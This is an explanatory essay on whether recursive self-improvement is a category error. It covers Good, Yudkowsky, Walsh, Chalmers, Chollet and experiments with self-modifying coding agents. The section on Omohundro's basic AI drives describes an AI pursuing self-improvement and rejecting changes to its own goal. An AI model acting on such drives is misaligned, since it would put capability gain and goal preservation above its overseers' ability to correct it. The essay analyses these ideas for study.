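# Is recursive self-improvement a category error when intelligence means pursuing a fixed goal?

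## What does the objection say, and what would make it true?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system raises its ability to make the next one. One of the oldest and most disputed predictions in the theory of artificial intelligence rests on this idea. If a machine could design machines better than its human makers can, it could design a better version of itself, that version could design a better one again, and machine intelligence would quickly rise far beyond the human level. This rise is called an intelligence explosion. People often confuse the two terms, but the explosion is a result that some expect from self-improvement, and someone can accept that machines could improve themselves this way while doubting that an explosion would follow.

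Most doubts about recursive self-improvement are empirical, such as whether chips, data or good ideas would run out first. But some critics argue that the idea is mistaken whatever the evidence shows, because it mixes levels of description. The standard picture of an intelligent machine is a device that pursues a goal very effectively without evaluating whether the goal is worth pursuing. The critics say that redesigning a mind is a different kind of thing from pursuing a goal effectively, so it makes no sense to describe such a device as making itself more and more intelligent. They often call this mistake a "category error".

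The objection has no single source. The phrase "category error" appears in recent essays and preprints, while the stronger versions were published under other names. As a result, several quite different objections share one label, and it is hard to judge any of them without the original argument in mind.

### The argument from 1965

The usual target is a few lines by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of the paper concerns something else, a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, which he thought the designer of such a machine would need. The argument itself goes like this:

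1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it is docile enough to explain how they can control it.

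Step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2. The definition covers all intellectual activities, and machine design is one of them, so the machine surpasses people at machine design. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, perhaps by denying that "designing machines" names one activity or that any machine could fit the definition.

A loop requires a step that the passage leaves unstated. Human beings presumably built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is the best machine they have made. If it designs better than they do, it can therefore design something better than itself. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, whereas a large organisation would probably build it, and a machine that outdoes every member of a laboratory might not outdo the laboratory as a whole.

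The deduction stops at step 4. If each machine managed only half the gain of its predecessor, every machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would never reach twice the first. So the word "unquestionably", which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps when it reprints the passage, rests on an assumption about returns on improvement, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible. Logic alone cannot establish that assumption, because it is about the world.

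The passage mentions no fixed goal. Good defined his machine by what it can do, and "docile" is the only hint about its goals. In the paper's abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess at the principles they would use. Later writers combined self-improvement with a fixed goal, so a critic who objects to that combination is objecting to their idea rather than Good's.

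### Seed AI

A chess player who studies openings gets better at chess. One who finds a better way of studying gets better at getting better. Studying openings, and for that matter playing, belongs to what theorists call the object level, the doing of a task; changing one's means of doing tasks belongs to the meta level. (The border is not perfectly sharp, since learning an opening also changes the player.)

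Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) builds a theory of machine self-improvement on a version of this difference. Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. His chapter divides any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while improvements to the content make further improvements possible. His examples are biological evolution and human culture. In evolution, each adaptation opens the way to others, but natural selection itself has not become smarter. In culture, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, though human brains have hardly changed since our species appeared. In a strongly self-improving process,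 changes to the content make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be of this kind because the content it improves is its own code.

The chapter also describes systems that fall short of recursive self-improvement. An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster, may make many improvements, but Yudkowsky counts none of them as self-improvements because the compiler applies a limited set of rigid routines and has nothing left to do once it has used them up. He places systems that search for improvements with raw computing power further along, but they need exponentially more of it for each equal gain. The last of his four stages is the only one in which a change to the system sometimes makes it smart enough to see possible changes that it could not see before.

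Popular summaries make stronger claims than the original 2002 chapter. LessWrong's entry describes a seed AI that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches or passes human level through iteration. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* adds that once a system can improve its ability to improve, each step yields exponentially more than the one before. The chapter supports neither claim. It says that self-improvement helps only when some intelligence already exists, that human programmers would dominate the early stages, and that the record of human culture gives no reason to expect growth to be at least exponential early on or at most exponential later.

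Proponents distinguished skill at tasks from skill at self-improvement more than twenty years ago, so a critic who accuses them of never having noticed the difference is wrong about the history. But a critic could still accuse them of relying on an argument that ignores the distinction, and that accusation is worth taking seriously.

### A goal that stays put

The model of a machine with a fixed goal comes from decision theory. An agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better ones. It also has beliefs, in the form of a probability P(o | a) for each outcome o given each action a. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by how probable they are:

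EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A fixed-goal optimiser is a system that chooses, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is its score on a single objective that it does not revise.

A chess engine, for example, might count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If it estimates that move A gives a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, A's expected score is 0.65. If move B gives a 60% chance of winning and 40% of losing, B's expected score is 0.60. The engine plays A, although B is more likely to win. Real engines use rougher estimates but choose moves in much the same way, without evaluating whether chess is worth winning.

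Only the goal, U, is fixed here. The engine's beliefs, search method and table of openings could all change, and it would still be a fixed-goal optimiser. Terms like "I suspect" and "self-doubt" don't apply to an engine, but it can have more or less instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal.

 

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis connects this model to very capable machines. The thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no restriction on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could outthink every human and care about nothing except chess. This means only that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely, and the thesis doesn't explain how a machine might come to have one goal rather than another.

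Even a machine whose only goal is chess would have a reason to improve itself, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave this standard argument in *The basic AI drives*. A sufficiently advanced system can alter its own software, and some alterations would help it reach its goals over its entire future, so the benefit can be very large. Omohundro concluded that almost all AI systems would have a drive towards self-improvement, and also towards self-knowledge, because a system needs a good model of itself to know which changes would help. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

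If the chess engine has time for 1,000 games and expects 0.65 points from each, it expects 650 points in total. It could instead spend the time of ten games rewriting its search routine, after which it expects 0.70 points a game. The remaining 990 games would then bring an expected 693 points, so the rewrite is better by the engine's own unchanged measure. By the same measure, the engine would reject rewriting its goal so that it plays draughts instead, because its expected chess points would fall to about zero.

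That example works only if rewriting is among the engine's available actions and the engine can predict what the rewrite would do. Ordinary chess engines meet neither condition. The reasoning also fails for some goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and another whose goal is to use as few resources as it can. These exceptions are the reason for the "almost". *Why we need friendly AI* uses the same qualification when it describes self-improvement as a useful intermediary to almost any set of final goals.

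Proponents can answer the crudest form of the objection by pointing out that self-improvement can be a means to an end, and that a fixed-goal optimiser chooses means to its goal. The objection therefore has to identify a different fault, and the kind of fault matters a good deal.

### Four faults that look alike

The term "category mistake" comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against Descartes's view of the mind as a second, non-physical thing attached to the body. In his best-known example, a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way everything he has already seen fits together, not one more building he could be shown. In another example, a newcomer to cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders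 do and then asks which player supplies the team spirit.

Those mistakes come from not knowing how to use the words. Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept correctly in daily life but misplace it when they theorise. For example, John Doe can be a friend or an enemy of Richard Roe, but not of the Average Taxpayer. If he keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will end up believing in a sort of ghost. An accusation of category error against AI theorists must be of this second kind, since nobody doubts that they can use the word "intelligence" in conversation.

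Philosophers have had trouble defining a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* finds the dictionary definitions too vague or simply wrong, and relies instead on examples such as "The number two is blue", which is odd in a way that "2 + 2 = 5" is not. In this report, a category error means giving a thing a description that cannot apply to things of its kind, so that no fact could make the statement true.

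One way to test for a category error is to negate the sentence. "The number two isn't blue" is about as odd as "The number two is blue", whereas "2 + 2 does not equal 5" is an ordinary truth. Ryle offers another test, which is to join the suspect term to an ordinary one. It makes sense to say that a shopper bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Neither test is infallible, since a sentence can sound absurd because of a factual assumption the listener hasn't noticed making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who don't.

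In the cricket example, team spirit is not a fielding position, yet it rises and falls, and a good captain can raise it. Likewise, even if intelligence is a way of performing tasks and not a further task, a system might still be able to act to increase its own intelligence. The critic therefore has to show that "makes itself more intelligent" cannot apply to a fixed-goal optimiser at all.

Equivocation is a different fault, in which an argument uses one word in two senses, so its premises don't connect. For example, strong chess players win most of their games, and strong things are hard to break, but it doesn't follow that strong chess players are hard to break, because "strong" means something different in each premise. We can test for equivocation by replacing the suspect word with a single definition throughout the argument and checking whether all the premises are still believable. In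 the argument for an intelligence explosion, the word to test is "intelligence", which sometimes means instrumental intelligence and sometimes means general intelligence, or competence across virtually all the domains that humans care about. Some critics also include the ability to reflect on one's goals in the second meaning.

Another mistake is to confuse a part with its whole, such as by crediting one battalion with all ten thousand soldiers in its division. A battalion can have a headcount, so only the number is wrong. The visitor to Oxford made a different mistake when he expected the university to be an extra item beside the colleges. The test for confusing part and whole is to name what does the improving and what gets improved, and to check that they are the same. A company, with its engineers, data centres and models, might improve itself year after year while none of its models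 improves itself.

The last possibility is an unsupported factual premise, which involves no confusion. The claim "This engine can rewrite its search routine and play better afterwards" may be false, but we could test it by letting the engine do the rewrite and counting the points it then scores. If a critic can describe an observation that would prove the proponent right, the dispute is about evidence.

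How much the objection damages the claim depends on what kind of mistake it identifies. If the claim is a category error, it would fail whatever engineers build. If an argument for the claim equivocates, that argument fails, but a better one could still support the same conclusion. If the claim confuses a part with the whole, it may still be true of the whole. If the claim lacks a supporting fact, that fact may still be found.

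### An example of the charge

In a 2026 preprint, Don Gaconnet explicitly states that the intelligence explosion hypothesis rests on a category error. He argues that the hypothesis depends on one claim, that the process by which AI improves itself is recursive. He sets out criteria for recursion, derived from a "Law of Recursion" in his own earlier paper, and finds that current methods do not meet them. In his view, AI developers have only feedback inside a fixed architecture, though he grants that this is significant engineering.

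Gaconnet's own method counts against calling recursive self-improvement a category error. He describes his criteria as falsifiable and says that the difference between feedback and recursion has measurable consequences for forecasts. If so, a future system could meet the criteria, and "AI self-improvement is recursive" would then be true. The negation test gives the same result, since "present AI systems do not improve themselves recursively" is an ordinary sentence and is in fact his finding. The dispute therefore seems to be over a factual premise. There is also some risk of equivocation if his law sets a stricter standard for "recursion" than proponents do, since they ask only that each improvement help with the next. Even if he is right about every system in use today, the 1965 argument was a conditional about a machine that did not yet exist, so showing that present systems don't meet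 the condition does not refute it.

Other researchers make a similar observation without drawing the philosophical conclusion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program only changes its own code, as some viruses do. The middle level, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and brings diminishing returns. The top level, strong recursive self-improvement, raises the capacity to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current language models and agents at the middle level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top. Their middle level is close to Gaconnet's "fixed architecture", but they treat the gap above it as a threshold and sketch designs that might cross it.

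What counts as fixed can also change. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), by a University of Cambridge team with collaborators from NVIDIA and Flower Labs, describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep those that do better. Such agents stall once they have learned everything that an unchanging test can detect, and the team reports a way for them to keep improving past that point. It is debatable whether this is recursion in a strict sense. Still, such a result could bear on Gaconnet's premise, whereas no experiment could bear on a category error such as "the number two is blue".

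The more serious objections are harder to answer. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet calls it a "category error" to picture intelligence as a quantity that can simply keep rising. Another objection is that what improves is always the larger system of people, tools and institutions that builds the machine, never a single machine. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask whether a mind general enough to redesign itself could keep a goal that it never questions, and this objection bears most directly on fixed goals. Two more doubts are partly mathematical: whether a formal optimiser with a fixed goal can improve itself at all, and whether self-reinforcing improvement has to rise without limit.

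## Does being good at tasks make a system good at improving itself?

In 2016, Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, as did many of his colleagues, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against such an explosion, and Walsh counts the "meta-intelligence" argument among the strongest. According to this argument, people who believe in the explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence.

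Walsh sees no reason why a program that uses machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities should also be able to improve the learning algorithm behind that progress. His main example is speech recognition, which had become dramatically better by 2016 through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Most of that improvement came from larger data sets, bigger networks and the processors to run them. The better recognisers did not improve deep learning itself, and the people who improved its algorithms found it hard.

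Walsh's other example is human beings. People can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning in general. Average performance on IQ tests rose over the last century (the Flynn effect), but slowly, and raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. Walsh suggests that electronic brains might struggle in the same way.

Both examples support a modest claim that few people would deny, that being good at something doesn't automatically make a system good at improving itself. A speech recogniser can't propose or test an algorithm, so its failure is weak evidence about a machine that can do both. The human example is stronger, because people are general learners and have long wanted to learn faster. But people can't edit their brains, or copy themselves and try an edit on the copy. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy,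 2017), a reply to Walsh, lists both abilities among the advantages of software. It also gives a reason for caution. People already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Access to its code is little use to a system that can't predict what an edit would do.

### Skill, learning and better learning

Walsh leaves "meta-intelligence" informal. Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, give the distinction a simple mathematical form. Let S(t) be a system's total problem-solving score at time t, assuming for the sake of argument that someone could define one. The rate at which the score rises, S′(t), is then the system's capacity to learn. They place problem-solving at the object level and learning at the meta level, and they think the word "intelligence" fits S′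 better than S. Four kinds of system follow:

- A conventional program has a constant score, so S′ is zero.
- Most machine learning algorithms improve towards a ceiling, so S′ starts above zero and shrinks towards it.
- A steady learner has a score that rises without limit at a constant rate.
- A runaway system has a score and a rate of learning that both grow exponentially.

If a conventional program scores 100 and a learner starts at 10 and gains 2 points a month, the program stays ahead for 45 months, although it never learns anything. A high score at a given moment therefore doesn't show how fast a system learns, and this part of Walsh's case is correct.

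The same notation shows that a system could be excellent at tasks, and at learning new ones, without recursively improving itself. Walsh's two-way contrast obscures this possibility. The steady learner keeps learning forever, but its capacity to learn never rises, because its designers fixed how it learns. Recursive self-improvement requires S′ itself to grow as a result of what the system does.

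Wang, Liu and Dougherty put their own reasoning program, NARS, among the steady learners, and they don't believe that anyone could build a runaway system. This is partly because of their view about the upper limits of intelligence, and partly because, they say, people who claim exponential growth never point to a system that achieved it by improving itself.

They also warn against drawing the line between levels too confidently. What counts as learning to learn in one design may be ordinary learning in another. Rewriting one's own source code doesn't mark the line, since programs in the old AI languages Lisp and Prolog have long been able to do that, and another program could get the same effect by changing its data. In 2018 they judged that trying out various designs and keeping the best was usually unrealistic because of the time, memory and risk involved, but by 2025 several groups were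 doing it.

### Designing AI is a task too

The usual reply to Walsh goes back to Good, who described an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. Yampolskiy similarly argues that a system that outperforms people in all domains would also outperform them in engineering, computer science and AI research, so it could improve its successor up to whatever limit physics or theory sets. On this view, improving intelligence is one of the tasks at which such a machine surpasses people.

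Yampolskiy answers Walsh's six arguments one by one and concedes the most on meta-intelligence. He writes that a superintelligent system will improve intelligence if that is possible, but that this possibility remains speculation, which probably makes the objection the strongest of the six. The two men therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and neither thinks the meaning of the word "intelligence" settles the matter.

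The reply also makes it harder to show that human-level AI exists, which proponents don't always acknowledge. If "human-level AI" means a system that does as well as people on examinations and benchmarks, then tests can show that one exists, but it doesn't follow that the system can do AI research. That does follow if the phrase means a system that matches people at everything, including AI research, but then the examination results are no longer enough to show that one exists. It is easy to equivocate by establishing the premise in the first sense and drawing the conclusion in the second, as in "the model outscores most mathematicians, so it will soon be redesigning itself".

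A machine can improve itself without getting better at self-improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that performs better after buying more memory of the kind it already has. To get better at improving itself, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory or find a better algorithm.

Yudkowsky had already separated the improver from the content it works on, and in his 2008 essays on recursive self-improvement he divided the levels more finely. The top level is metacognition, the process that builds a mind, which for humans was natural selection. Next comes cognition, the machinery of the mind itself, followed by knowledge and then the object level, which includes tasks such as building a bridge. Humans have transformed their knowledge and their work at the object level, but not their own cognition. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI would be new because its object-level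 work, such as writing AI software, would change the cognition that does the work.

A system that can improve itself might not improve much, because the gains could shrink with each round. To show that they wouldn't, someone has to specify how strongly one level affects the next. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful attempt to do this.

### What has to amplify itself

Walsh cites one sentence by Chalmers as an example of confusing skill with self-improvement. In it, Chalmers predicts that soon after machine learning produces an AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and so get a better AI. But "we" here means human engineers, so Chalmers isn't claiming that a machine could improve itself. Walsh may be right that engineers improve learning algorithms slowly, but this sentence doesn't show that Chalmers confuses skill with self-improvement.

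Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
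4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them.

Self-improvement enters at step 3. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators, so it can create something more intelligent than they could have made. The new system can do the same in turn, and so on. Every round relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Walsh objects to this inference. But Chalmers does not confuse intelligence with the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls the link between them the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he lists ways it could fail, one of them being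 that "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers".

His support for the assumption is weaker than the rest of the paper. He says that small differences in design capacity between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is that Alan Turing gave us the computer, while an average person would have given us nothing important. Even if that is true, it shows that better designers produce better designs, not that more intelligent systems are better designers, which is the disputed claim.

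Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does without intelligence altogether. He replaces it with a "self-amplifying" capacity, roughly one that rises together with the ability to create systems that have it. The exact definition is worth setting out because it shows what the evidence would have to look like. Let G(x) be system x's score on some capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score on G of any system that x is able to create. (The mark no longer means a rate of increase, as it did in S′.) Then G is self-amplifying relative to x if:

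- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create something with a higher score than its own; and
- for any two systems a and b downstream from x, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

"Downstream" systems are those in a chain of creation that starts with x and in which G keeps rising.

For example, suppose human programmers score 100 on a scale of programming ability, and the best AI programmer they can create scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as its creators, so the second condition requires it to be able to create one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next system would score at least 133.1, and after 49 generations the score would exceed 100 times the human level. If the best system that the first AI programmer could create scored only 112, each generation might still build a slightly better one, but programming ability would not be self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense.

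The argument also needs a capacity H that people care about for its own sake, such as scientific reasoning. H only has to rise eventually when G rises far enough, and doesn't have to amplify itself.

Speech recognition, one of Walsh's examples, is an H in Chalmers's terms. Walsh saw it improve without any improvement in the ability to design learning systems, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require that connection. It requires that increases in G lead to further increases in G, and that H rises as a result. The restated argument therefore depends on whether any real capacity fits the definition of G. Chalmers suggests programming ability and calls the suggestion "not unreasonable", which was about the strongest claim anyone could support in 2010.

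### A coding agent that edits its own code

Programming is also the capacity on which researchers have run something like the experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that repeatedly modifies itself. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The 2025 system replaces proof with trial:

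1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent's test results go through a fixed procedure that produces a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench, which asks for changes to real Python projects, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

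These scores alone don't contradict Walsh, since a fixed improver working on a product could have produced them. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, however good the agents it produced became. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the version in which improved agents made the modifications overtook it. So within coding, agents that were better at the task also seemed to be better at making improvements.

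The team assumed that a higher score on coding tests indicates a greater ability to self-modify, because modifying oneself is a coding task. The changes the agents made fit this assumption. They learned to view a file by line instead of whole, to replace a single string instead of rewriting everything, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. All of these would help with any codebase, including the agent's own. The gains also persisted when the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best one solved 59.5%.

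In the Polyglot runs, the agent ran on o3-mini when taking the tests and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when modifying itself. The score therefore measured how the agent's code performed with one model, but the next improvement depended on the same code running on the other. This makes the score a rather indirect sign of how well the agent modifies itself.

Much of the system also never changed. The language models were frozen, so no agent learned by having its network retrained. People wrote the rules for choosing parents, the procedure for turning test results into proposals, and the tests. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

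In 2025, a research team at KAUST found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for self-improvement. For example, one agent might solve 50% of the problems but have no descendant that gets beyond 51%, while another solves 40% but has a descendant that reaches 60%. A search that follows the scores would choose the first agent, even though the second leads to a better one. The team's Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it pools the whole clade's test results to decide which agent to modify next. The team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of this measure of a clade's potential could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. In practice, nobody knows the true value, because most of the descendants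 don't exist yet.

The earlier work already showed signs of the mismatch. Two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, presents the clade measure as an approximation of the Gödel-machine ideal, and it seems to be a better guide than the score. The finding matters for Walsh's argument because it comes from coding, where being good at tasks and being good at self-improvement should be most closely related. If the two abilities diverge in coding, they probably diverge more in other domains.

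When a language model has no tests to run, being good at answering questions doesn't seem to make it good at improving its answers. In a review of the literature, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe models that critique and revise their own answers. The improvement usually stops after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, the models can't reliably correct their own reasoning and often do worse after revising it. Some fail to fix a mistake even when they are told exactly where it is.

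### An improver that can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because coding is both the test and the means of self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Hyperagents*, which has the same lead author as the 2025 paper on the machine. They note that if the test were poetry, writing better poems wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at modifying its own code. This is more or less Walsh's point about speech recognition, made by people who build self-improving systems.

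They address this by letting the system edit the improver. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. Both start out simple. The task agent passes the question to a frozen language model and returns the model's answer. The meta agent receives the code, the results so far and the number of rounds left, and can change anything in the code.

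The team ran each method five times and reports medians. On one task, predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper, hyperagents improved their score from 0 to 0.71 in 100 rounds, while a reviewer program designed by people scored 0.63. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the correct format. On another task, writing the reward function, or scoring rule, used to train a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.372.

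When the researchers froze the meta agent in its original state, the system scored 0 and 0.213, significantly worse on both tasks than when the meta agent could change. Hyperagents did not clearly beat human experts, though. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised by hand for the two tasks scored 0.59 and 0.348, too close to the hyperagents' scores to distinguish with five runs. On the full Polyglot coding test, hyperagents scored 0.267 and the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.307.

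The next experiment bears most directly on Walsh. The team moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This time they froze the meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and measured the gain. They also moved each part of the hyperagents separately.

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain | 95% interval |
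|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Although the transferred hyperagents initially scored zero at grading mathematics, they had considerable skill at producing agents that could do it. This clearly shows that the two abilities are distinct. But the result is also evidence against Walsh, because the meta agents had learned to produce better agents by modifying themselves on other tasks.

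The hyperagents had acquired fairly ordinary methods. One wrote itself a tool for recording scores from round to round and checking whether they were rising. It also had a memory where it stored conclusions, such as that the changes made in generation 65 had over-corrected, so that generation 66 accepted nearly every paper. A good laboratory keeps records like these whatever it studies, which may be why the benefit carried over to mathematics.

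The size of the effect calls for caution because the baselines were weak. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent usually failed to produce a single useful grader, and the original task agent again scored zero because of formatting. With self-editing turned back on and 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience on other tasks seems to have given the hyperagents a head start, but there is no good evidence that it improved their final performance.

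Because the researchers froze the meta agent in the transfer experiment, they measured how well it improved task agents, not how well it improved meta agents, which is what recursive self-improvement depends on. The earlier comparison, in which changeable improvers beat frozen ones, is indirect evidence that meta agents can improve meta agents, but nobody in this line of work has yet shown that a better improver makes a still better improver, generation after generation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

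*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that a program that never changes could in principle simulate a self-modifying system's whole history of edits, including edits to the improver, as long as the available models, tools and feedback stay the same. Self-modification may save an enormous amount of time, but it doesn't let the system solve a problem that no fixed program with the same resources could solve. On this account, the step from the object level to the meta level is less mysterious than it sounds, because an improved improver is a more efficient program. Whether the gain in efficiency is large enough to matter has to be measured.

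These experiments don't test part of Walsh's claim, his doubt that a learning system could improve the learning algorithm that gave it its skill. In all of them, a company had already trained the language model, and the agents changed only the software around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training code but left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing power.

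### AI systems that do AI research

The companies that train the models are trying to close that gap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. If the figures are right, a language model now does a sizeable part of the work that produces its successors, which no speech recogniser ever did.

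One weakness of these figures is that Anthropic compiled them about its own product and used its own models to make the ratings. Another is that the index measures who leads the work, not what it achieves. A company could hand a quarter of its research to a model and still improve its models at the same pace, so a rising share of model-led work doesn't by itself show that each improvement helps with the next.

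Outside tests have been less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

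Two cases are very few, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their question, but the split is still suggestive. Engineering resembles the coding tests on which self-modifying agents have done well, because it's easy to check whether a program runs or a training run is faster. There is no such test for deciding which results to believe, and an agent that gets better at engineering may not get better at that.

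## Is intelligence a quantity that can rise without limit?

Walsh and the people he criticises disagree about what makes intelligence grow, but both treat it as a quantity. Walsh openly states this as a supposition and doesn't pursue it further. Chollet (2025), by contrast, described intelligence as a process and skill as what the process produces in *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*, a talk at a start-up school in San Francisco. He called it a "category error" to credit a finished program with intelligence.

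The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports that Chollet compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new roads to places that nobody could reach before. In this analogy, a program that handles only the situations its makers foresaw is a road, however good it is. In a February 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on his weblog, Chollet had similarly said that a system can be useful in known, fixed scenarios without any intelligence.

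This may well be the kind of mistake that Ryle described, since it makes no sense to say that a road builds quickly or slowly. But the charge doesn't apply to recursive self-improvement, because a system that rewrites itself isn't a finished program. Chollet himself says that AI research turned in 2024 towards "test-time adaptation", in which a model changes its own state while it works on an unfamiliar problem. A process like this can have a rate. A construction company that lays ten kilometres of road this year may lay twenty next year, and the difference between companies and roads doesn't stop it from reaching forty. Chollet needs another argument to show that there is a limit. He gives one, but in it he speaks of a misconception rather than a category error.

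### A ratio with a best possible value

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The heart of his formula is a ratio:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's training covers. Priors are the knowledge and assumptions the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The full formula averages this ratio over many tasks.

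Suppose Ana and Ben reach the same standard in Portuguese, Ana after 100 hours of lessons and Ben after 400. Ana looks like the better learner unless she already spoke Spanish. In that case, her head start counts along with her hours of lessons, and Ben may be the better learner. The study notes *chollet general intelligence test* state that, of two systems that do a task equally well, the one that began with less knowledge counts as the more intelligent.

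In a later post, Chollet argued against the idea that a future AI might have "10,000 IQ", calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He wrote that people should imagine a ball getting rounder instead of a tower getting taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, there is little left to improve, whereas a tower can in principle always get taller. Towell quotes the post and argues against it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

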